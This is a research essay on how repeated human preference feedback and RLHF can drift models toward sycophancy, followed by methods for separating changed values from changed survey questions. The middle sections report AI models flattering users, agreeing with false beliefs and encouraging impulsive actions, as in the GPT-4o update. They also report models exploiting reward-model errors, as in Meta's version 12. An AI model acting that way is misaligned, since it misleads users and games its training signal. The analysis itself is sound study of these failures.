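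For some purposes, wording that everyone can accept is enough. Members of a coalition government need a programme they can all sign, though they may sign it for different reasons. Their agreement is real as long as they interpret the text the same way when they act on it. In the voting-age example, the agreement would last until someone proposed a bill. A researcher could discover the disagreement earlier by asking the five members which policies they think the statement supports. If they still divide 3–2 over votes at 16, they agree on the wording and perhaps share a general concern for young people, but they have not settled the question they came to discuss.

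## Do the stimuli drift towards what pleases people?

Within a single discussion, the Habermas Machine picks statements that it predicts the group will like. This kind of selection can also build up over many rounds. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they like best. The JourneyDB dataset collects these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from pictures that somebody preferred to three others. Researchers call it curation when people's picks from one model's outputs become training data for the next.

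### What repeated picking does

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if this continues for many rounds. In each round, a model writes K responses, a person picks one, and the developers retrain the model on the picks. The reward r(x) is how much people like response x. As in Fukuda and Inoue's survey, the chance that the person picks x is its weight, here exp(r(x)), divided by the sum of all K weights.

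Let pₜ(x) be the share of x among the model's responses after t rounds. If K is large, about K × pₜ(x) of the responses on show are x. The sum in the denominator is about K × Zₜ, where Zₜ is the average of exp(r) over everything the model writes. K cancels, and the share of x among the picks is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × exp(r(x)) / Zₜ

Each round therefore multiplies a response's share by exp(r(x)) and rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After t rounds,

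pₜ(x) ∝ p₀(x) × exp(t × r(x))

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

RLHF leads to a similar formula. If β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the ideal result of training is proportional to p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β). So t rounds of picking have the same effect as one run of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. The effective penalty gets weaker every round, even though nobody trained a reward model or chose a penalty.

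The result assumes that the same reward governs every choice in every round, that the model trains only on the picks and reproduces their proportions exactly, and that the reward has a maximum, with the original model already able to write responses at or near it. Picking then changes how common responses are but never adds new ones. Real language models are less predictable, because training on some flattering responses can teach a model to flatter in ways it never did before.

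Picking also removes the differences that people choose by. When K is large, the average of exp(r) grows in each round by its variance divided by its current value:

Zₜ₊₁ = Zₜ + Varₜ(exp(r)) / Zₜ

The average can't exceed the maximum, so the increases must eventually shrink to nothing, and so must the variance. In the end, every response has the maximum reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this happens even if people choose between only two responses at a time, although smaller sets slow it down.

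They also ran ten rounds with a model that generates small images in ten categories. In each round the model produced 50,000 images and they kept 2,500, using an image classifier's scores in place of people's preferences. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed a plane, the model ended up producing planes. In another run, the reward was its confidence in whichever category it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any category, but the classifier's confidence was higher for some than for others, and the mix of categories became more and more uneven. A trait can therefore spread without anyone wanting it, if it tends to come with something people do want.

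### A flattering reply over ten rounds

Suppose that people prefer a flattering version of a reply to a plain one 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. The model flatters in 10% of its replies at first, so the odds of flattery are 0.1/0.9. Each round multiplies them by exp(0.5), or about 1.65:

odds after t rounds = (0.1 / 0.9) × exp(0.5 × t)

After four rounds, the odds of a flattering reply are 0.82, so 45% of replies flatter. After ten rounds, the odds are 16.5, and 94% of replies flatter. Yet people offered both versions would still choose the plain one 38% of the time, the same as at the start. Their mild preference for flattery has nearly eliminated plain replies because it acts again in every round.

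These figures apply when people pick from many replies at once. If they choose between two at a time, the share of flattering replies reaches only 22% after four rounds and 53% after ten, and takes about 20 rounds to reach 94%. It rises slowly at first because most pairs contain two plain replies, and choosing between those doesn't change the share.

The same arithmetic shows how the choices stop being informative. Suppose the developer tests the many-reply version of the model by showing annotators 1,000 random pairs of replies. Only pairs with one flattering and one plain reply show whether people want flattery.

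| Rounds completed | Replies that flatter | Pairs with one of each, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 180 |
| 4 | 45% | 495 |
| 10 | 94% | 108 |
| 15 | 99.5% | 10 |

The loop at first makes the comparisons more informative about flattery, but later makes them almost useless. Suppose that people have grown tired of flattery by round 15 and now prefer the plain version 62% of the time. With ten relevant pairs, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points, too wide to detect a 24-point change. More than 99% of the chosen replies would flatter whether or not people liked it, because almost all the available replies would.

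### Which traits grow

A general rule for what spreads comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a user's false belief. If a share p of the model's answers has some trait, training on the reward changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r) among answers with the trait and m₀ is the average among the rest. In the flattery example, the first round adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.65 / 1.06, or 5.5 percentage points. If a model knows the facts well and almost never agrees with a false belief, p is close to zero and there is little for training to amplify.

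Because the rule uses exp(r), a few very popular answers can outweigh a low average. Suppose half of a model's answers to mistaken users agree with the mistake. One in 20 of these is charming and scores 1, and the rest are dull and score 0. Every correction scores 0.2, which is higher than the 0.05 average for agreement, so agreement falls from 50% to 47% after two rounds of picking from many answers. But the share of charming answers grows fastest, so agreement rises to 75% after five rounds and 99% after ten. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would think the feedback was making the model more honest.

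In experiments with several models and datasets, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing answers higher than corrections. The gap in scores predicted whether sycophancy then rose or fell. They stress that optimisation amplifies this bias but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. Developers who learn that reward from people's choices should look for the source of the bias in those choices.

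### Original data as a brake

Developers can limit the drift by mixing in original data. If a share α of the training data always comes from the original model, a response's new share is α times its share under the original model, p₀(x), plus (1 − α) times its share among the picks. In the flattery example with many replies per choice, flattery settles at about 19% with 50% original data. It settles at 57% with 20% original data and at 78% with 10%, so a small amount of original data preserves some plain replies but leaves them in the minority.

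Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move if original data makes up more than (K − 1)/K of the mixture, where K is the number of responses people choose among. This threshold is half for two responses and three-quarters for four. Even with this limit, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value. In their image experiment, a mixture with two-thirds original images kept the ten categories roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

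Restarting from the original model has a similar effect in RLHF. Wolf and colleagues note that Anthropic did this in each round of its weekly loop. If the penalty weight is 1 and people's tastes stay the same, flattery in the example would be at about 15% after every round. But if the weight were only 0.1, a single run would raise flattery from 10% to 94%, as much as ten rounds of picking. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how far a model has drifted unless the developer also reports where each round started and how strong the penalty was.

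### When people's tastes differ

Ferbach and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds a random term to each response's reward to represent differences between people and changes in one person's mood. When people choose from many responses, each round then multiplies a response's share by the average of exp(reward + random term).

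This favours responses that divide opinion. Suppose a flamboyant style is as popular on average as a plain one, but its appeal varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while the plain style's appeal never varies. The average of exp(random term) for the flamboyant style is then exp(0.5), so it spreads as fast as flattery did in the earlier example. When many responses are on show, a few flamboyant ones will happen to suit the person choosing, and those get chosen. If there were only one flamboyant and one plain response, each would be chosen half the time.

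Without original data, the model still ends up writing only the responses with the highest average reward. Zhao and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can then completely change which responses those are, as when two styles are almost tied. This matters less in practice than it sounds, because a reward gap of 0.01 takes about 100 rounds to multiply the odds of the higher-reward style by 2.7. With enough original data, the end point is stable. If people choose between two responses and 75% of the data is original, changing every reward by up to 0.01 can move the model's distribution by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

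Zhao and colleagues draw the random term separately for each response shown. This fits passing moods better than lasting tastes, because someone who hates flattery will dislike every flattering response in the set. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) model lasting tastes with two reward functions. For each choice, one of the two is picked with a fixed probability and applied to the whole set. They prove that both kinds of response can survive without any original data, provided that the two rewards favour clearly different responses and neither is used too rarely.

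We can apply their update rule to flattery if we suppose that one group likes it exactly as much as the other dislikes it. The table shows the level at which flattery settles when people choose from many replies, both if everyone's taste is mild (62–38) and if everyone's taste is strong (95–5).

| Choices made by people who like flattery | Flattering replies, mild tastes | Flattering replies, strong tastes |
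|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 91% | 61% |
| 70% | 100% | 72% |

When people have strong tastes, the mix of replies roughly matches the mix of people. If their tastes are mild, a modest majority can eliminate the other style, because people who only slightly dislike flattery will often pick a flattering reply when most replies are flattering.

Experiments by Falahati and colleagues fit this pattern. They used the same kind of image model as Ferbach and colleagues and measured the variety of categories by entropy, which is 2.3 when all ten categories are equally common. Entropy ended at 1.10 with two equally weighted preferences and at 0.03 with a single preference. When one of two preferences had only 30% of the weight, entropy was 0.04, almost a complete collapse. In a test with the small language model GPT-2, preferences for more widely separated text lengths preserved more variety.

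The protection disappears if a developer pools everyone's choices into one reward model. In the 60% row with strong tastes, the pooled choices favour flattery 59% of the time. A single reward model learns this as a mild preference that everyone shares. Repeated optimisation against that model would eventually eliminate the plain replies that 40% of choices strongly favour.

### Does fresh feedback correct the drift?

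Simulations by Wolf and colleagues seem more encouraging. They used a large reward model in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained much smaller reward models to learn those scores from the large model's choices between responses. In the first round, training the language model too hard against a small reward model eventually made the true reward fall sharply, because the language model learned to produce responses that the small model wrongly scored highly.

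The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed over four rounds of fresh comparisons, but gains levelled off after about three rounds and a small gap remained. Training each reward model on all the batches so far worked best. Training on only the latest batch, or on a fixed-size sample from all of them, was less effective but still better than a single round. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued from the latest version, the model often couldn't recover from earlier mistakes.

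Pooling helps in the flattery example because the early batches contain many pairs with one flattering and one plain reply. A reward model trained on all the batches can still use those comparisons after the new pairs stop including that contrast. But the old pairs don't show whether people have since changed their minds.

These results don't contradict Ferbach and colleagues, because the two studies are about different kinds of drift. A model can drift towards responses that its reward model scores highly but people don't like, and fresh comparisons reveal the reward model's errors. It can also drift towards responses that people do pick, in which case fresh comparisons make the drift look like an improvement. The simulation used a fixed true reward. If that reward had favoured flattery, a more flattering model would have counted as an improvement in every round. The simulated annotators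 also couldn't tire of flattery or learn to expect it.

### Meta's version 12

Meta's AI characters are a good example of drift towards a reward model's errors. Before each release, Nie and colleagues measured how often their reward models preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually 50–65% on conversations with real users. For version 12 it jumped to 70.7%, while on conversations with internal testers it dropped to 43.7%.

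The release then did badly in a seven-day test that randomly assigned users to the old or new version. Engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, rose by only 0.05%. Engagement depth, the amount of use among those who used them, fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model where its scores were unreliable. They set a ceiling of 65% on later win rates, with 60% as the ideal, and engagement rose again in versions 13 to 15.

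The random assignment makes it likely that something about version 12 caused the poor result. The two win rates support overfitting as the explanation, since a general improvement should have raised both. But after version 12 the team adopted the ceiling and also changed the annotation guidelines and training data, so the later recovery doesn't show how much the ceiling helped.

Emojis are the most visible symptom, but they can't be the whole explanation, because their use spiked in versions 11 and 12, and version 11 was one of the most successful. The stimuli can also drift towards a trait that plays no part in the scores. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Language models tend to copy the style of the conversation so far,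 and the training conversations already contained emojis.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

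Before the release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

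Unlike version 12, this update did well with users in the test before release, so fresh feedback of the same kind would probably not have stopped it. The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison that added only the thumbs-up reward. It also isn't a case of slow drift over many rounds, since OpenAI changed the reward signals themselves and sycophancy rose within a single update.

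Nie and colleagues found that users often gave thumbs-up ratings at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave them to the clarifying questions that had made a good answer possible. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings could therefore learn to flatter, even if users were only marking the end of a useful conversation.

### Do people prefer agreement?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It examines three collections of human choices: comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness project, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries compared four responses at a time. An AI grader scored how far each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also assessed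 whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, its labels for inappropriate agreement matched the human majority 92% of the time.

The preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative somewhat more often than it was less agreeable. Ties were the most common result everywhere.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
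|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these datasets weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the difference was more than 14 points in both the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite similar earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found only slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets.

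Even a weak preference can have a large effect when feedback is repeated. Excluding ties, people in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. In the earlier example with many replies and no original data, a gap of that size would raise flattery from 10% to 80% in ten rounds. Community Alignment's gap of 0.1 would raise it to only 23%. This comparison is rough because most of the agreement in these datasets isn't flattery, and real training usually includes something to limit the drift.

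The figures also don't show that people chose a response because it agreed with them. In Chatbot Arena, the two responses usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also be clearer or more complete. This uncertainty matters more for learning what people value than for predicting drift, because a model retrained on the chosen responses will copy their agreeableness whatever people's reasons for choosing them.

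#### Voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena also publishes its results as a leaderboard. A developer who tries several versions of a model and releases the one that wins the most votes is curating whole models instead of single responses. Votes can change a model's style quickly, as they did in RSI Arena.

On leaderboards, the greatest concern is that people prefer agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's insistence that they did nothing wrong in a quarrel where they clearly did. When users made such claims, Chatbot Arena's preferred responses were more agreeable by 23.4 points, nearly three times the overall margin. The margin was only 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly favoured the less agreeable response.

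The preference for agreement was also stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points against 7.8), but weaker in the Anthropic data (2.9 against 12.5). Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the three projects put people in different roles. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers imagined themselves as users. The datasets also differ in their people, topics and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the role.

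#### Sycophancy without human choices

Models can become more sycophantic even if nobody's choices favour it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI judge in place of people to train a small model. They chose values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement, then wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised each value and another that suppressed it. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher under the instructions that emphasised the values.

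They also tested 14 finished models with and without a profile of the user placed directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by seven points without further training. This is relevant to the GPT-4o update, which changed memory as well as feedback. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Is pleasing people the same as serving their values?

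A defender of these loops could reply that a model that drifts towards what people pick is working as intended. If people enjoy playful characters, producing more of them is an improvement, and a developer who insists on solemn ones is imposing its own taste. The results for valid claims also show that much of the agreement people prefer is deserved. For example, someone who has correctly worked out what is wrong with their car doesn't benefit from an assistant that argues.

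This reply is strongest for matters of taste and weaker where people like an answer only because they believe it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together may be pleased to hear yes, but would not stay pleased if they learned the answer was wrong, so correcting them serves a preference they already have. The Chatbot Arena result on invalid moral claims is harder to judge, because people disagree about many moral questions and an AI grader applied the label "invalid". Some users who want comfort after a quarrel may also know that they are getting a generous version of events.

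The reply also treats a choice between two responses as if it were a choice between two assistants. Suppose half of users' business plans are good, and an assistant praises 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. A plan it praises then has a 90% chance of being good. If the assistant praises every plan, that chance is 50%, the same as before the user asked. Each user may prefer the response that praises their own plan, but if the developer trains on all of those choices, no user can learn from praise whether their plan is good.

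In Ferbach and colleagues' model, the reward of a response doesn't depend on how common the response is. In reality, people might come to discount praise that they always receive. Praise would then appeal to them less, and the drift could slow or reverse as long as there were still enough plain replies to choose from. If nearly every reply were already flattering, their choices would barely reflect this change in preference.

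OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is sensible, because by then people who acted on bad advice have had time to discover that it was bad. The plan works less well when the system has changed what people want, as in Bob's case.

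## How can a study tell changed values from changed questions?

Researchers can separate the two by asking some of the old questions again in the second round and deciding at random who gets old questions and who gets new ones. Suppose 80% of respondents choose the cautious option in the first round. In the second, a random half of the respondents answer the old questions and the other half answer the new ones:

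| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 80% | not yet written |
| Round 2 | 78% | 60% |

Without the 78%, caution would seem to have lost 20 points of support. With it, the fall splits into two parts:

60 − 80 = (78 − 80) + (60 − 78) = −2 − 18

The old questions stayed the same, so 2 points of the change came from the respondents. The respondents in the two halves of the second round differ only by chance, so the other 18 points came from the change in questions. This crossed design measures A(v2, q1), which two ordinary rounds leave out.

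The 2 points may still be noise. With 1,000 independent answers to the old questions in each round, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6 points

The change in support on the old questions could be anywhere from a 5.6-point fall to a 1.6-point rise. The 18-point gap has a margin of about 4 points if 1,000 people also answer the new questions, so chance can't explain it. Reducing the margin on the old-question change to 2 points would require about 3,200 people to answer the old questions in each round.

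The margin of error depends on whether the answers are independent. If 100 people give ten answers each, and each person's answers have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the margin grows to about 6 points. Asking the same people in both rounds can reduce the margin. If 1,000 people answer one question in both rounds and a fifth switch sides, in either direction, the margin is about 2.8 points.

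The 2 points also apply only to the old questions. To measure change on the new questions, researchers can repeat some of them in a third round, much as Zwick and colleagues proposed for NAEP.

### When surveys change their wording or method

In a split ballot, survey researchers randomly divide respondents between two versions of a question. In a 2005 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of people favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors help them commit suicide. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% chose the economy as the issue that mattered most to their vote when it appeared on a list, compared with 35% when they had to name an issue themselves.

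A change from telephone to web can have a similar effect. Pew Research Center (2015) randomly assigned 3,003 people to answer 60 questions by phone with an interviewer or alone on the web. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the largest difference was 18. When Pew later moved its US surveys online, its trends tended to break more on sensitive subjects such as personal finances. Pew now warns readers in its reports where the switch may explain a change.

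The European Social Survey, which covers about 30 countries, is replacing face-to-face interviews with questionnaires that people fill in themselves. UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026) describes the current round as a "bridge" wave, with half the sample using each method. The survey's director, Rory Fitzgerald, said in its *Round 12 Survey Specification published* that using both methods would help users understand how the switch affects trends.

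In an earlier comparison, the European Social Survey (2024) used face-to-face interviews and self-completed questionnaires in Great Britain and Finland during the same round, so the passage of time could not explain differences in the answers. But such a bridge can leave the cause of a difference unclear, because different people may respond to each method. If the self-completed questionnaires showed less trust in politicians, the reason could be that people are franker without an interviewer present, or that distrustful people are more willing to fill in a form than to speak to an interviewer.

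Sometimes nobody runs the old version alongside the new one. In 2013, new health insurance questions disrupted the trend in the US Current Population Survey. *Modeling a Bridge When Survey Questions Change* (2019) estimated what the old questions would have shown by using another survey, whose uninsured rate had followed a parallel trend. Suppose the old questions put the uninsured rate at 15% and the new ones put it at 12% a year later. If the other survey's rate fell by 1 point that year, the old questions would probably have given 14%, so the redesign would account for 2 of the 3 points of decline. This method only works if the two surveys' rates would have kept moving together without the redesign.

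### Fresh respondents and harsher voters

Giving the old questions to newcomers as well helps show whether panel conditioning explains the 2-point fall. If returning respondents choose caution 78% of the time and newcomers 80%, and the samples are large enough to trust the gap, taking part in earlier rounds probably explains the fall. If both groups choose caution 78% of the time, panel conditioning probably isn't the cause.

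*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared returning voters and newcomers on Chatbot Arena, where visitors can choose a winner, call a tie or vote that both answers are bad. The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

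Across all votes on the site, the share rose only slightly, from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, because voters became harsher while the models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that the share rose by 17.8 points on unchanged pairs over the whole period. The same subtraction as in the crossed design implies that better models lowered it by roughly 17 points. These figures are approximate because most pairs were on the site for only part of the period.

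Panel conditioning can't explain all of the rise. Among people casting their first recorded vote, those who arrived later were harsher on the same pairs, by 1.25 points per month. Returning voters became harsher by 1.9 points per month, or 1.5 after the researchers adjusted for how many votes each had already cast, so practice may account for part of the change. However, the site identifies voters by network address, so some "first" votes may have come from people who had already voted from another address.

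When voters did choose a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often in August 2024 as in January, so these choices alone don't show the change in standards. Voters may have given harsher verdicts because they expected more of the same qualities or had become better at spotting errors, so the verdicts don't necessarily mean that people value different things.

The models stayed the same, but visitors wrote their own prompts, so the answers varied. Controlling statistically for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely reduced the trend. A stricter test would have new voters judge saved prompts and answers.

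### Noise and selection

Repeating a question within a round as well as between rounds helps to separate changed minds from noise. Let w be the share of people who contradict themselves within a round, b the share who do so between rounds, and c the share whose usual answer has changed. If everyone is equally noisy in both rounds, then

b = (1 − c) × w + c × (1 − w)

and therefore

c = (b − w) / (1 − 2w)

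If 15% of people contradict themselves within a round and 24% do so between rounds, then c, the share who changed their minds, is 0.09/0.70, or about 13%. The group total might move by only 2 points if changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people over three to five sessions each, repeating six choices about who should get a kidney twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the choice. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Constant noise would produce the same disagreement however far apart the sessions were, so some people had probably changed how they decided.

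Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations and recommend asking people for their reasons too.

The choice of which questions to repeat can make values seem to change when they haven't. Suppose a survey asks 100 questions, 50 people answer each, and true support is 70% on all of them. By chance, the ten questions with the highest measured support will average about 81%. If the researchers repeat those ten because the results were striking, support will seem to fall by about 11 points in the next round. Choosing the repeated questions at random prevents this.

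An adaptive rule can also select questions on which one side does unusually well. Chatbot Arena's rule, for instance, favours new models and pairs whose relative performance is uncertain, according to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024). To check for this, a study can reserve a tenth of each round for questions drawn at random from a fixed pool. If support for caution falls on the adaptive questions but not on the random ones, selection is a likely cause. In a round of 2,000 answers, only 200 would be to random questions. A result of 60% would then have a margin of error of about 7 points, so this check can reveal only large effects.

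*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) describes a survey that asked the same 44 questions in 2025 and 2026. The order of the average answers was almost identical in both years, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This doesn't show that the answers stayed the same, because the rank correlation would be 1 even if every average had fallen by the same amount. Financial worry about food, for example, fell from 0.35 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper calls the comparison "a benchmark and not a decomposition" because the repeated questions differed from the new ones.

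### Wording and first impressions

A cautious reply may lose support because it is badly written. To check, researchers can write the same choice in several ways and randomly assign which version each person sees. Suppose people choose the cautious reply 78% of the time when it is warm, 70% when it is plain and 62% when it is curt, so tone makes a difference of up to 16 points. If support later falls by similar amounts on all three versions, the appeal of one wording can't explain the fall.

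Ghafouri and colleagues compared how harmful people rated differently worded prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency tests can't detect someone who always understands "helpful" in a way the researchers didn't intend. Schuman's random probes are better suited to detecting such misunderstandings.

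People may also like a reply at first and think less of it later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during a conversation can reward immediate approval. Researchers can check for this by asking again later.

Some answers will change between rounds anyway, as they did after three days in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If 100 people first choose a flattering reply and 100 choose a plain one, noise should move about as many people each way. If 40 abandon the flattering reply and only 15 abandon the plain one, the flattering reply has probably lost some of its appeal.

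### Re-judging old responses in RLHF

An AI developer can apply the crossed design by mixing stored pairs of responses into the current annotators' work. Meta could have taken 1,000 pairs from the September batch of its chat-character project and given them to the December annotators without marking them as old. Suppose two September annotators agreed on 70% of these pairs. If a September annotator and a December annotator agree on 69%, there is little sign of change, but if they agree on only 60%, the annotators' values, their instructions or their reading of the task have probably changed. Giving the old instructions to a random half of the December annotators would show how much the instructions contributed.

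Researchers can't use test sets with old labels to tell changed values from changed questions. Meta tested its Llama 2 reward models on comparisons it had kept out of training, measuring how well the models predicted choices that annotators had already made. Suppose a reward model matches 70% of the stored labels, but current annotators would reverse 20% of them. Its score on the stored labels would still be 70%, but its accuracy against current judgments could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on which labels the annotators would reverse.

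A developer can also keep a fixed reference model in every round, as RSI Arena did with NVIDIA Instruct. This is a weaker test of the annotators than old pairs are, because the model's answers change with the prompts.

Chen and colleagues tested how well votes on unchanged models can be used to correct for harsher voting. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. This correction helps a developer tell whether a model has got worse, but someone studying what people want from AI should report the change in standards instead of removing it.

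Most existing datasets don't allow these checks. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used RLHF datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, datasets often include timestamps, but they identify annotators less reliably and usually don't record what the annotators had seen before. Developers need to plan for these checks from the start, especially since Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on annotators' preferences as an open question.

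*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also points out that collecting more labels won't remove a shift that many annotators share. If a stressful month makes them all prefer more soothing replies, they will probably judge the old pairs differently too, and the crossed design will correctly show that the annotators changed. Having them judge the pairs again after the stress has passed would show whether the change lasted.

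### Repeated questions about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* is a global survey of views on AI that asks a core set of questions in every round, along with others that cover topical subjects or come from partner organisations. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds, and that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

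The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports results from three rounds between March and August 2025. The share of people who agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives rose slightly with each round. With about 1,000 people in a round, a rise of less than about 4 percentage points between two rounds could be due to chance.

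The mix of respondents also varied between rounds. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores each sample from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the world's population. A score of 0.9 means 10% of the sample would have to come from other groups to match. By continent, the third round scored 0.886 and the fifth 0.773, so at least 11% of the sample must have shifted between continents. If trust in AI were 20 points higher in the continents that gained respondents than in those that lost them, this shift alone would raise overall trust by about 2 points. Weighting every round to the same population would correct for this shift.

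The Global Dialogues repeat a core set of questions, which makes them much better suited to measuring change than a survey that replaces all its questions. But the core and topical questions cover different subjects, so comparing them can't show the effect of new wording. To measure that effect, the organisers would need to give old and new versions of a question to randomly assigned groups in the same round.

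### What repetition costs

Each comparison of old responses leaves one fewer for the current model's responses. If a developer collects 10,000 comparisons a week and uses 1,000 for old pairs, the random error in estimates about the new responses grows by about 5%. If half the comparisons go to old pairs, it grows by 41%. A small share therefore adds fairly little error, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small subset of repeated items can be useful, though they leave open how much checking is needed to improve the data.

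Long studies also lose people. Of the 1,227 participants in the kidney study who passed the attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions.

Respondents may also recognise a repeated question and give the same answer to appear consistent, which would hide a real change. The kidney researchers shuffled the patients and their features to prevent this. In RLHF, old responses may stand out because they are worse than the rest. Putting them in a separate batch would restore something like their original context but also make the repetition easier to notice. Annotators who have never seen the old pairs can't recognise them, but their answers can only show whether the group's judgments have changed, not whether any one person's have.
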